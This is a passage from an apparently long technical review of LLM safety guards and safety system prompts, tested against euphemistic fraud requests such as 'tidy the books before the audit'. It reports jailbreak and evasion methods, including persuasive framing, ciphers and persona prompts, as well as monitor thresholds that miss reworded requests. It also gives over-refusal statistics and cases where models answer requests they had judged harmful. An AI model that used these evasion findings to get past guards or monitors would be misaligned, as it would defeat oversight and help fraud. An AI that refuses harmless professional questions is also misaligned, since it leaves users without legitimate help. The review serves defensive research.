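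The paper's text describes ShieldGemma as blocking most inputs, including harmless ones, but its table contradicts this. The table's positive class is "benign", and its precision and accuracy figures fit only if ShieldGemma let nearly everything through.

This result does not show that word weights recognise harm better than a language model. The training and test prompts came from the same sources, so the word-weight classifier could have relied on phrases that recur in jailbreak templates. ShieldGemma is designed to detect harmful content, which many prompt injections don't contain. Rao and colleagues also removed harmless prompts that could plausibly resemble attacks, so the 13 per cent figure excludes those a word-weight classifier is most likely to misjudge. Since the classifier learned to recognise jailbreaks, it might well let through even the open request to falsify accounts.

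### Coded terms and toxicity scores

In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues took hateful messages that named a group, replaced the name with a dogwhistle, and scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that rates how toxic a text is. Perspective consistently rated the dogwhistle versions as far less toxic than the originals. The rest of each message stayed the same, so the difference in score comes from the substituted term.

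The experiment is about coded terms that replace the names of groups. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, found that they rely disproportionately on identity words to detect hate speech and often flag harmless text that contains them. Replacing a group's name therefore removes the cue that matters most to such a classifier. "Tidy the books" instead removes the verb for the criminal act, which could affect a score more or less than removing a group's name does.

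No one seems to have directly replicated the 2023 experiment on newer guards. *Lost in Moderation* comes closest. It used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a score, to examine hate speech that the services had missed. Implicit hate speech accounted for about 20 per cent of the misses and positive words for about 10 per cent. Words such as "brave", "strong" and "respect" appeared to make the classifiers more likely to judge a text harmless, much as "tidy" does in the invented example. The services also missed some hate speech that used a new term for its target.

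Perspective's scores also affect more recent tests. Harsh and colleagues compared 14 guards on 79,331 texts, 43,393 of which they counted as unsafe. Of these, 31,583 came from a collection in which a text counts as unsafe if its Perspective score exceeds 0.5. If Perspective underrates coded hate speech, some of it will be labelled safe in the benchmark, and a guard that correctly flags it will be marked wrong.

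One finding from Harsh and colleagues is weak evidence about euphemism. Llama Guard 4, from Meta, missed 18.9 per cent of "explicit" harm and 83.0 per cent of "implicit" harm, which they take as a sign that it matches keywords. The 83.0 per cent figure appears to be the average of its miss rates for harassment, threats and profanity, and profanity is close to the opposite of mild wording. The team also removed financial crime from the benchmark, so the benchmark probably contains nothing like the accounts request.

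### Guards that output a verdict

Many recent guards are language models that read a taxonomy and a request together and write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The score comes from the probabilities that the guard gives to those two words. For Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's guard, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compute

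s = log P("unsafe") − log P("safe").

In their tests, the two words together had at least 99.8 per cent of the probability, so the formula used for the word weights also converts s into P(unsafe | x). A score above zero means a probability above 0.5 and normally the verdict "unsafe".

A guard of this kind can use word order and context to distinguish tidying the books in a library from tidying a company's books before an audit. Its training text may also have included the second phrase as a euphemism. However, this analysis takes time. The GLiGuard paper reports that Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard from Alibaba, took 426 milliseconds to process a text of 64 tokens.

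GLiGuard, a much smaller language model than Qwen3Guard-8B, reads the text and all the candidate labels together and scores every label in one pass, without writing an answer. This took 26 milliseconds. On five public collections of prompts, GLiGuard had an average F1 score of 87.7, and Qwen3Guard-8B had 88.7. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

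Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context or policy. "Help me tidy the books before the audit" seems to fit this label. An operator who wants to either block or allow each message must decide which to do with controversial ones. Harsh and colleagues measured the effects of this choice with a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the guard. The false positive rates in the table were calculated from their other figures.

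| "Controversial" counts as | Detection rate | Share of flags that are correct | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 46.75% | 89.12% | about 7% |
| Unsafe | 83.97% | 68.79% | about 46% |

The same guard ranks tenth out of 14 for detection under one choice and first under the other. Harsh and colleagues prefer the second because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm. An accounting firm's assistant would be hard to use if its guard flagged nearly half of harmless messages. However, the harmless texts in this benchmark come from a collection built to study toxicity and are probably harder to classify than ordinary office requests.

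The instructions given to a guard can also affect its accuracy. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested five guards with seven prompt templates. Accuracy varied by only 1 percentage point for Qwen3Guard-8B but ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 per cent for ShieldGemma-2B.

### Public prompts and new ones

Young's main experiment tested ten openly available guards on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and included 500 harmless conversations. The study added 145 new prompts, 10 of them harmless. Most of the new prompts use contextual framing, which presents the request as part of a research project, a security review or other professional work. The table gives the accuracy of six of the guards.

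| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | −9.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | −26.2 |

Qwen3Guard, the most accurate guard overall, fell from 91.0 to 33.8 per cent. The average of these two figures, weighted by the number of prompts, matches the 85.3 per cent that Young reports for the whole test.

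The comparison is slightly uneven, because harmless prompts make up more than a third of the public set and only 7 per cent of the new one. Young gives separate totals for harmful and harmless prompts, which allow a fairer comparison. Qwen3Guard flagged about 90 per cent of the harmful prompts in the public set and between 29 and 36 per cent of those in the new one. The new set is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, but the gap is far larger.

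Young suggests that training-data contamination may explain the fall in scores. If a guard's developers trained it on the public prompts, or on close copies, it could recognise them without having learned much about harm in general. This is plausible, since some of the public jailbreaks had been circulating since 2022, and the guards with the highest public scores lost the most. However, the nine guards for which Young gives separate figures all scored between 24 and 51 per cent on the new prompts, so a higher public score generally meant a larger drop, whatever the cause.

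The new prompts are also worded differently from the public ones. Many public prompts ask openly for malware or a phishing email, while a typical new prompt gives a professional reason for asking. A guard that had never seen any of the prompts might still find the open ones easier. Young accepts that the data cannot prove contamination. A better test would use new prompts written as bluntly as the public ones. If a guard failed on those too, unfamiliarity would be a better explanation than wording. The study did include ten new direct requests for harm, but the breakdown of errors by category leaves them out.

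The labels may also explain some of the fall. Across all guards, 87.3 per cent of judgements on the 28 business-framed prompts and 73.8 per cent on the 47 research-framed prompts were misses. But some of the example prompts that Young counts as attacks read like ordinary questions. One is about how a company would detect and mitigate a disinformation campaign. Another, from a category of borderline cases, is about which household chemicals people should never mix, which is standard safety advice.

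A guard may well be right to pass such prompts. The annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.89), but they could have agreed on a standard that was too strict. The 33.8 per cent figure therefore probably understates how well Qwen3Guard would detect clearly harmful requests in professional language. The figure also mainly concerns contextual framing rather than euphemism.

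Two of the guards sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it, which a word-weight model cannot do. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6 per cent of its responses and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1 per cent. In one case the Granite guard wrote a fake news article. Young treats such answers as a new route to harmful content, but in a normal deployment users never see what the guard writes, so the more likely damage is that the system gets no usable verdict.

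### General-purpose models as judges

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes BELLS, a benchmark from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. BELLS varies the harmfulness of a question separately from the way the user asks it. It has 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions that use encoding, stories or automated rewriting. One of its 11 categories is fraud and deception.

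Most of the specialised products in the test reacted to the form of the prompt. They flagged questions inside familiar jailbreak templates, even if the question was how to make hot chocolate, and often passed plainly harmful questions. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard detected none of the plain prompts in some dangerous categories, such as malware and hacking. LLM Guard did well on some sophisticated jailbreaks but detected none of the questions encoded in Base64. A product like this could pass both versions of the accounts request, even the one with the word "falsify", because neither uses a jailbreak template.

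Some of these products are designed only to detect jailbreaks. The BELLS paper tests them on harmful content as well, arguing that a deployed misuse filter has to handle both. That is a good reason for an operator not to rely on one such product alone, but the harmful-content results are a poor measure of how well the product detects jailbreaks.

The researchers also prompted general-purpose models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Grok 2, to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. Without further training, these models scored better overall than the specialised products. Detection of harmful jailbreaks and detection of plain harmful prompts each make up a quarter of the overall score, and the false positive rate on plain harmless prompts makes up the other half. The score excludes the borderline prompts, so a model that flags many harmless lookalikes could still score well.

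Combining judges may help a little. In a trial on 100 prompts, a vote among three models raised the best detection rate from 90 to 94 per cent, a difference of at most four prompts.

When given a prompt directly, models often acted against their own verdict on it, answering prompts they had called harmful or refusing prompts they had called benign. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did one or the other on about 30 per cent of prompts, and Mistral Large and Grok-2 did so on more than half. Asking a model only for a verdict in a separate call can therefore catch some requests that the same model would have answered, but making an extra call to a large model for every message costs far more than running a small guard.

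The BELLS tests of guards and judges date from January and February 2025, and the guards and judges have both changed since. The results support using general models to judge harm. However, none of the three groups of rewritten prompts consists of euphemisms, so the results do not show how these models would treat a euphemism such as "tidy the books".

### Monitors inside the model, and persuasive framing

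Some monitors use the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, instead of reading the text separately. These activations may indicate that a request is harmful even when the model answers it. Latent Guard, for example, compares them with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests and flags the request if they are closer to the harmful average.

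In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues tested this idea on 15 open models with 2,248 reworded requests. Of the 1,712 harmful requests, 750 included a persuasive argument to make them look legitimate, 662 had surface changes such as slang, technical terms or misspellings, and 300 used jailbreak tactics. The 536 harmless requests either contained alarming words or were framed like jailbreaks.

To compare the methods fairly, the team set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged the same share of harmless requests as the main model refused, typically 4.5 per cent. The table gives the share of harmful requests each method caught, as the median over the 15 models.

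| Method | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Word weights (TF-IDF) | 24% |
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Jev, a commercial yes-or-no model | 67% |

Latent Guard did no better than a list of word weights when it read the model's activations at the end of the request. When it read them just before the reply, it did better than the model's own refusal, but by then the activations mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. If a persuasive argument gets the model to answer, Latent Guard's score falls too, so the later reading can't serve as an independent check.

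Jev estimates the probability that a request meets a written definition of harm. Its result is consistent with the BELLS finding that a capable general judge outperforms specialised guards, but its developer, TypeSafe, has not published the model's size or training data.

Persuasive framing often got past several checks at once. For three of the models, the team counted the framed requests that the model answered and that both Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard, at both positions, let through.

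| Model | Requests that passed all three readings and got an answer | Share of the 750 framed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 366 | 49% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 411 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 568 | 76% |

One of these requests was about fabricated documents, and its stated purpose was fraud prevention. Gemma-3-12B responded by describing common techniques for fabricating invoices.

The counts overstate how often users obtained harmful help. The team counted a reply as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of standard refusals. Another language model examined 45 such replies to framed requests and found harmful help in only 4. Many of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used phrases not on the list. The 45 replies came from a partly different set of models and were not chosen from the requests that had passed every monitor, so the proportion does not apply exactly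 to the counts. The counts are better evidence about the monitors, because the monitors passed the requests regardless of how the model replied.

Llama Guard 3 failed here mainly because of its threshold. When it flagged the plain version of a request, it flagged the framed version only 11 per cent of the time. But rewording hardly changed how it ranked requests. The chance that a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one fell by at most 3 percentage points for any type of rewording. For example, if a plain request scores 3, its framed version −1 and most harmless requests below −4, the framed version still scores well above most harmless requests but falls below the cut-off of zero.

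A lower threshold would therefore recover many of these requests, but it would also flag more harmless ones. With its threshold set to flag about 1 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 per cent of the harmless prompts with alarming words or jailbreak wrapping. An assistant for auditors would receive many honest questions with alarming words in them. Jev had a milder form of the same weakness. Persuasive framing reversed its verdict on 46 per cent of the requests it had caught in plain form.

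These results probably apply less well to euphemism. The models refused a median of 65 per cent of the requests with surface changes and only 5 per cent of those with persuasive framing, so giving a legitimate-sounding reason was much more effective at avoiding refusal than changing the words. Neither group tests mild wording on its own, and the surface changes include misspellings and rephrasing as a question, so the 65 per cent is not a refusal rate for euphemisms.

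### GLiGuard's own errors

Zaratiana and colleagues also read a sample of GLiGuard's mistakes on the five prompt collections. They give examples of the kinds of error but don't report how often each occurs.

Several of the harmful prompts that GLiGuard missed were long fictional scenarios, and others used indirect wording. One asked whether to aim for large vehicles to "take out more cars", which is harmful in meaning but contains no openly harmful word. Of these examples, it is the most similar to "tidy the books". Mild wording does not explain every miss, because GLiGuard also passed an openly harmful request for an advertisement to persuade children to eat laundry detergent.

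The false alarms often involved wording that can suggest harm or an attack. GLiGuard flagged a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime, and the researchers attribute such errors to words such as "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". It also flagged a request for marketing help that began by telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, much as the BELLS products flagged the hot chocolate recipe.

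GLiGuard's attack-strategy labels, which include "policy evasion", might help catch disguised requests. The team tested a rule that flags any prompt given one of these labels. Adding the rule to the basic verdict raised F1 by 2.7 points on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, but lowered it by 2.7 points on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where it caused more false alarms. The default version of GLiGuard omits the rule, so a prompt that it labels only as policy evasion still passes as safe.

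Some of GLiGuard's apparent errors come from doubtful labels. In one dataset, a question about how to "wipe out the competition" is labelled unsafe, while another prompt asking the assistant to find a hit man is labelled safe. "Are you doing well today?" is labelled unsafe because it was judged as part of a longer conversation, which GLiGuard never received.

Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that the guard's real error rate is lower than the benchmarks suggest, but they examined only cases where the guard and the label disagreed. When a label is wrong and the guard makes the same mistake, the benchmark counts the guard's answer as correct. Euphemistic requests are especially likely to produce these hidden errors, because wording that misleads an annotator can also mislead a guard trained on annotators' labels.

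## Safety instructions in the system prompt

With a system-prompt safeguard, the operator adds safety instructions to the text the main model reads and leaves the decision to that model instead of a separate guard classifier. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers its developer set during training.

The added text can still change the reply, because a language model writes one token at a time and computes the probability of each token from everything before it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, write the probability of a reply y, given a system prompt s and a user message u, as

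q(y | s, u) = Π q(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, s, u),

where the product runs over all the tokens in the reply. Since s appears in every factor, changing the system prompt can change the probability of any reply, including a refusal.

### How safety prompts shift refusals

A safety prompt might help a model recognise harmful requests, or it might only make the model more willing to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared these explanations in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, using eight open models with 7 billion parameters each. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions around the same verbs, such as how to dispose of evidence and how to dispose of recyclable materials. For each question they recorded the model's hidden state, the set of numbers it has computed by the end of the input.

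In a two-dimensional plot of these states, a straight line separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones even without a safety prompt. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions, towards the region where the model refuses more often, but did not noticeably improve the separation. The team modelled the chance of refusal with logistic regression, as in the word-weight example above, but with a score f that depends on the question's position in the plot.

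Suppose a safety prompt adds 2 to f, the log-odds of refusal, for every request. Refusals of "falsify the accounts" would rise from 50 to 88 per cent, and refusals of "tidy the books" from 2 to 13 per cent. Refusals of a trainee auditor's question about how people falsify accounts might rise from 20 to 65 per cent. In this invented example, the prompt affects the trainee's question far more than the euphemistic request.

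The measured effects varied a lot between models. One Mistral model answered 65 per cent of harmful questions without a safety prompt, 20 per cent with a standard one from Meta, and 55 per cent with a shortened version. Llama-2-chat answered none of the harmful questions even without a safety prompt, and adding Meta's prompt raised its refusals of harmless questions from 4 to 21 per cent.

Among the harmless questions, Zheng and colleagues kept only the clear cases, and they discarded pairs in which GPT-3.5 refused the harmless question. Their finding that models already separate harmful from harmless questions may therefore not hold for a request like "help me tidy the books before the audit", which could be either.

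In November 2026, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, reported a similar pattern in 13 models, including much newer ones. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, which told the model to give priority to answering, refusing, asking for clarification or one of five other aims. From the refusals they computed

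d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more of both.

The average c was 0.553 with prompts that prioritised answering and 0.302 with prompts that prioritised refusing, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this drop in c would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74 to 82 per cent and refusals of harmless ones from 4.0 to 6.7 per cent. The type of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on d′. More specific instructions also made models refuse more without reliably improving d′.

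The evidence is weakest for the most capable models. Ten open models each received 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 each. The method also counts every reply other than a refusal as a failure, even when a model answers a harmful request with harmless advice.

### Three designs

The simplest design is the self-reminder, which Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. The operator puts the user's message between two short instructions. In the first, the operator tells ChatGPT to answer the query responsibly and avoid harmful or misleading content, and in the second, the operator repeats the reminder.

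The team tested it on 580 attacks, made by pairing each of 58 jailbreak prompts with each of 10 harmful instructions. All but one of the jailbreak prompts asked the model to adopt a persona free of the usual rules. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% |
| Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% |
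| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest because all four models are several generations old. The Vicuna result is still informative, however. Vicuna's developers had not trained it to follow human values, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder works only if the model has already learned what it is being reminded of.

The reminder had little effect on most ordinary language tasks, such as translation and summarising. But those tasks contain few requests that a cautious model would refuse, so they are a poor test of over-refusal.

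Zhang and colleagues' intention analysis adds a step before the answer. The operator first instructs the model to state the essential intention of the user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and legality, and to begin its reply with a fixed phrase that introduces the intention. The model then receives the conversation so far, including the stated intention, and an instruction to give a final answer that strictly follows safety policy. The instructions accompany the user's message, and the operator's normal system prompt stays in place.

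Zhang and colleagues compared this method with the self-reminder on several kinds of jailbreak. The table gives average attack success rates for five of the eight models.

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | Intention analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 48.0% | 2.85% |
| MPT-30B-Chat | 70.0% | 51.3% | 8.34% |
| DeepSeek-67B-Chat | 60.0% | 5.40% | 3.73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.5% | 1.03% | 0.03% |
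| GPT-3.5 | 3.96% | 0.78% | 0.16% |

Without a defence, only 3.96 per cent of these attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded, although Xie and colleagues had measured 67.21 per cent. The two teams used different attacks and different versions of the model, so neither figure applies to GPT-3.5 in general.

Intention analysis slows responses and can make models less helpful. The average time per request rose from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds for Vicuna-7B. DeepSeek-67B-Chat's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 86.4 to 78.6 per cent, though some other models' scores barely changed. A version that combines both stages uses less computation and worked nearly as well on Vicuna-13B. On the weaker ChatGLM-6B, however, 39 per cent of one set of attacks succeeded against the combined version, compared with 6.12 per cent against the full version.

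An operator can also let a program search for the best wording. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, start with a handwritten safety instruction and have a language model rewrite it into many candidates. They score each candidate on pairs of examples:

score = α log P(refusal | jailbreak + patch) + β log P(normal answer | harmless request + patch).

The weights α and β set the balance between refusing attacks and answering ordinary requests. The program keeps the highest-scoring candidate patches, replaces some of their words with synonyms, swaps sentences between them and has the language model revise the results. After many rounds, the operator appends the best-scoring patch to every user message.

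On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the patch reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 51.5 to 3.8 per cent, and the self-reminder reduced it to 6.3 per cent. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 81.37 per cent with neither defence, 82.98 per cent with the patch and 64.84 per cent with the self-reminder. Xiong and colleagues found that their patch worked better after the message than before it, while Xie and colleagues found that a reminder in only one position worked better before the message.

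The examples limit what the search can learn. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary tasks, so the score is unlikely to penalise a patch that makes the model refuse a trainee auditor's question about fraud. The harmful examples were openly worded requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and jailbreaks built from such requests, so the score does not reward a patch for refusing a mildly worded request such as "tidy the books".

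A matched test of a related method, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), gives more reason for caution. RPO also attaches an optimised safety text to the message, and Xiong and colleagues found that it cut average attack success on Llama-2 from 51.5 to 16.8 per cent. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested RPO on five other open models against 20 attacks. With RPO, the average success rate rose by 3.2 percentage points according to the main judge, a language model that labels replies as harmful or harmless. The rate showed no clear change under a second judge and fell by 2.0 points under a third, which checks only for refusal phrases.

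The effect varied widely between attacks, which the average does not show. RPO lowered the success of two attacks by 36.2 points each and raised the success of four others by 14.6 to 25.5 points. According to the main judge, adding the safety text turned a harmless reply into a harmful one in 17.7 per cent of matched cases. An operator who tests a safety prompt on a few attacks could easily misjudge how it performs on the rest.

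### "If the request is harmful, refuse"

Most safety instructions contain a condition, even if they don't use the word "if". The baseline defence prompt in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) instructs the model to refuse requests for harmful, illegal or unethical content, and specifies what to do "when such a request is encountered". It does not specify whether "tidy the books" counts as such a request.

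The chance of a refusal can be written as

P(refuse) = r × a + (1 − r) × b,

where r is the chance that the model judges the request harmful, a is the chance that it refuses after judging the request harmful, and b is the chance that it refuses otherwise. A model need not decide in two separate steps, but the formula separates two ways in which the safeguard can fail. The table uses invented values, with b at 0.01.

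| Request | r | Refusal rate if a = 0.90 | Refusal rate if a = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Help me falsify the accounts before the audit" | 0.95 | 86% | 95% |
| "Help me tidy the books before the audit" | 0.10 | 10% | 11% |

A stricter instruction that raises a to 1 adds over 9 points for the open request but only 1 point for the euphemistic one. This is because the euphemism lowers r, and telling the model more firmly to refuse harmful requests does little to raise it.

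A model could follow a self-reminder perfectly and still answer the euphemistic request. It might suggest matching receipts to bank statements and listing missing invoices, which is responsible advice for an honest bookkeeper but of little use to a forger. The risk is greater if the user has mentioned invoices that the auditors must not see, because a model that still interprets "tidy" as housekeeping might suggest moving them out of the main ledger.

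Intention analysis makes the model more likely to notice that remark, because it has to write out what the user wants before it helps. But if the first stage produces "the user wants to put company records in order", the second stage starts from the model's own interpretation of the request as harmless.

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the stated intention is wrong by replacing it with a placeholder or random words. The attack success rate on one set of jailbreaks stayed below 10 per cent even when every intention was wrong, which suggests that much of the protection comes from the rest of the procedure. They also found that the procedure makes the model attend less to the jailbreak text.

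Neither result is very reassuring about euphemism. The experiment did not include a plausible harmless intention, which could mislead the model more easily than an obviously useless random string. A euphemistic request such as "help me tidy the books before the audit" also contains no separate jailbreak text for the model to ignore.

Xie and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence that the self-reminder works better when a request contains openly harmful words. It worked better against instructions for openly harmful acts than against requests for misinformation. One explanation they suggest is that the first group often contained words that signal obvious ill intent, such as "blackmail". Another is that developers had trained the models more thoroughly on those subjects. The experiment did not compare open and mild versions of the same request, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

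An operator can change when the model should refuse instead of wording the instruction more strongly. Some of Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts include a fallback, such as refusing by default when the model is uncertain whether a request is safe. This could catch euphemisms that leave the model uncertain, but it would also turn away many honest users, as a blocklist entry for "tidy the books" would.

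The prompt can instead tell the model to ask a question when the user's intention is unclear. An honest bookkeeper can answer "I need to sort the receipts by month" and carry on. Someone who wants forged accounts can lie, but would then have to ask for the forgery more explicitly to get a useful reply. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the type of prompt changed how often models refused, asked for clarification or offered limited help, but the overall association was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1.

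### When the model recognises the harm and still helps

A model can also identify a request as harmful and answer it anyway, which corresponds to a low value of a in the formula. Intention analysis makes this failure visible because the model writes out the request's intention before it replies. Among the models that identified the harmful intention almost every time on two sets of jailbreaks, the share of harmful final replies ranged from 0.3 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 19.3 per cent for MPT-30B-Chat.

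One cause is that the operator tells the model not to help with fraud, while the user asks it to help. Both instructions arrive as text in the same context, and a model trained to be helpful may follow the user's.

Developers try to prevent this by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the idea in 2024. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a user's attempt to override a system instruction to be safe.

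Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank the model provider's system message first, followed by the application developer's message, the user's message and the output of tools such as search engines. They define the rule with sets of acceptable replies. B₀ contains every possible reply, and Cᵢ contains the replies that satisfy the instructions of source i. Going down the ranking,

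Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any replies in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids help with fraud. If a user asks for help falsifying accounts, no reply can satisfy both messages, so the model should follow the system message and refuse. If the user asks for help to "tidy the books", many replies satisfy both, such as advice on sorting receipts. The rule correctly allows these and excludes advice on backdating invoices. But the model can apply the rule only if it knows which replies would assist a fraud, and that may depend on what the user means by "tidy".

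Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts of this kind. A system message might forbid the model to reveal a PIN or require it to write valid JSON. A second language model wrote user messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and revised them after seeing which ones failed. A short program checked each reply, and training rewarded those that followed the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message had declared non-confidential, and refusing these counted as a failure.

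Across 16 tests, the share of conflicts the model resolved correctly rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. In a separate safety test with a written policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent. The team had left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because a simple program cannot grade them reliably, so the safety improvement came from practice on other conflicts. Some other results worsened slightly, including the win rate against another OpenAI model on realistic tasks, which fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

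This is good evidence that training can make a system-prompt safeguard more reliable, but weaker evidence about euphemism, because most of the training conflicts are explicit. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) has the same limitation. In one type of test, for example, the user directly asks for a word that the system prompt forbids. Guo and colleagues illustrate their safety result with a request that had both harmless and harmful uses, but they do not report a separate rate for such requests.

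Other researchers train models to reason about the conflict before they answer. For *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half of the user messages in the training set so that they conflicted with the system prompt. The model being trained had to work out how the two messages related, reject the conflicting part and help with the rest. For the accounts request, that would mean sorting the records but declining to hide any.

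Describing the ranking in the system prompt seems much less effective than training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks and reports that performance dropped sharply when instructions conflicted, and that stating the ranking helped little. In one study it reviews, models responded more to claims of social authority than to the intended ranking. A user who says that the finance director has approved the changes might therefore have more influence than the ranking allows.

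*Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, cites studies in which models followed instructions inconsistently over several turns. It also cites evidence that adding guidelines can make replies less stable, so an operator who adds rules after each incident may weaken the earlier ones.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on internal activations could predict whether a model would follow the operator or the user when their instructions conflicted. Its balanced accuracy was 93 to 97 per cent in three models. One model in the study followed the user by default when the system prompt and the user asked for different output formats. Both instructions were explicit, however, and a conflict over format is much simpler than a disguised request for fraud.

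### The prompt-based defences in the SRD-GUARD tests

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues used all three designs as baselines when they evaluated their own defence, SRD-GUARD, which rewrites a request before judging it. The two target models were Llama-3-8B-Uncensored, a version of Meta's model with little built-in protection against harmful requests, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a current model with refusal training.

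The team took 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and disguised each one with three methods. DeepInception places the request inside layers of fiction, and CIPHER encodes it. UNIATTACK, which the same researchers developed earlier, surrounds it with misleading context. To measure over-refusal, they used 300 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

The table gives the results for intention analysis. The first three columns show the share of attacks that failed to obtain harmful output, and the last shows the share of harmless requests refused.

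| Target model | UNIATTACK | CIPHER | DeepInception | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Uncensored | 97.89% | 68.33% | 87.56% | 45.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.50% | 99.17% | 99.50% | 38.33% |

Intention analysis stopped most attacks but also made both models refuse a large share of harmless requests. Without any defence, the models refused only 5.67 and 10.00 per cent of these requests. The original tests by Zhang and colleagues did not reveal this increase in refusals because they measured helpfulness with general questions instead of harmless requests that resemble attacks.

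The self-reminder and the defensive prompt patch were less protective and less restrictive. Wang and colleagues compare SRD-GUARD with the average of all three baselines. If that average weights the baselines equally, it implies that these two stopped an average of about 49 per cent of attacks on the uncensored Llama and about 77 per cent on DeepSeek, with average over-refusal of about 4 and 14 per cent respectively. The weaker protection on Llama fits the earlier Vicuna result, since a model without refusal training has little refusal behaviour for a safety prompt to reinforce.

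These attacks use framing and ciphers, so the results are only indirect evidence about euphemism. Once a model removes the frame or decodes the text, it can apply its safety instruction to an openly harmful request. A euphemism has no frame or cipher to remove, so intention analysis might stop far fewer euphemistic requests. The over-refusal results are more directly relevant to an accounting firm, whose auditors and trainees have to ask about fraud in plain words.

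## Whether models understand coded terms, and whether they then refuse

A model may comply with a euphemistic request because it takes the mild words at face value (a decoding failure) or because it understands the harmful meaning and helps anyway (a refusal failure).

### What each explanation predicts

If models give harmful replies mainly because they don't recognise coded terms, such replies to well-known terms should become rarer as models improve, because better models recognise more terms and their existing refusal training then applies. The remaining failures would involve new, rare or foreign expressions. If models mainly understand the terms but fail to refuse, harmful replies would stay as common or become more common, even as understanding improves, until developers train models to refuse coded requests as well as explicit ones.

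A similar formula gives the share of harmful replies:

harmful share = d × h₁ + (1 − d) × h₀,

where d is the share of requests that the model decodes, h₁ is the share of harmful replies when it decodes the request, and h₀ is the share when it does not. The table uses invented values to show what happens when a better model decodes 90 per cent of requests instead of 50 per cent.

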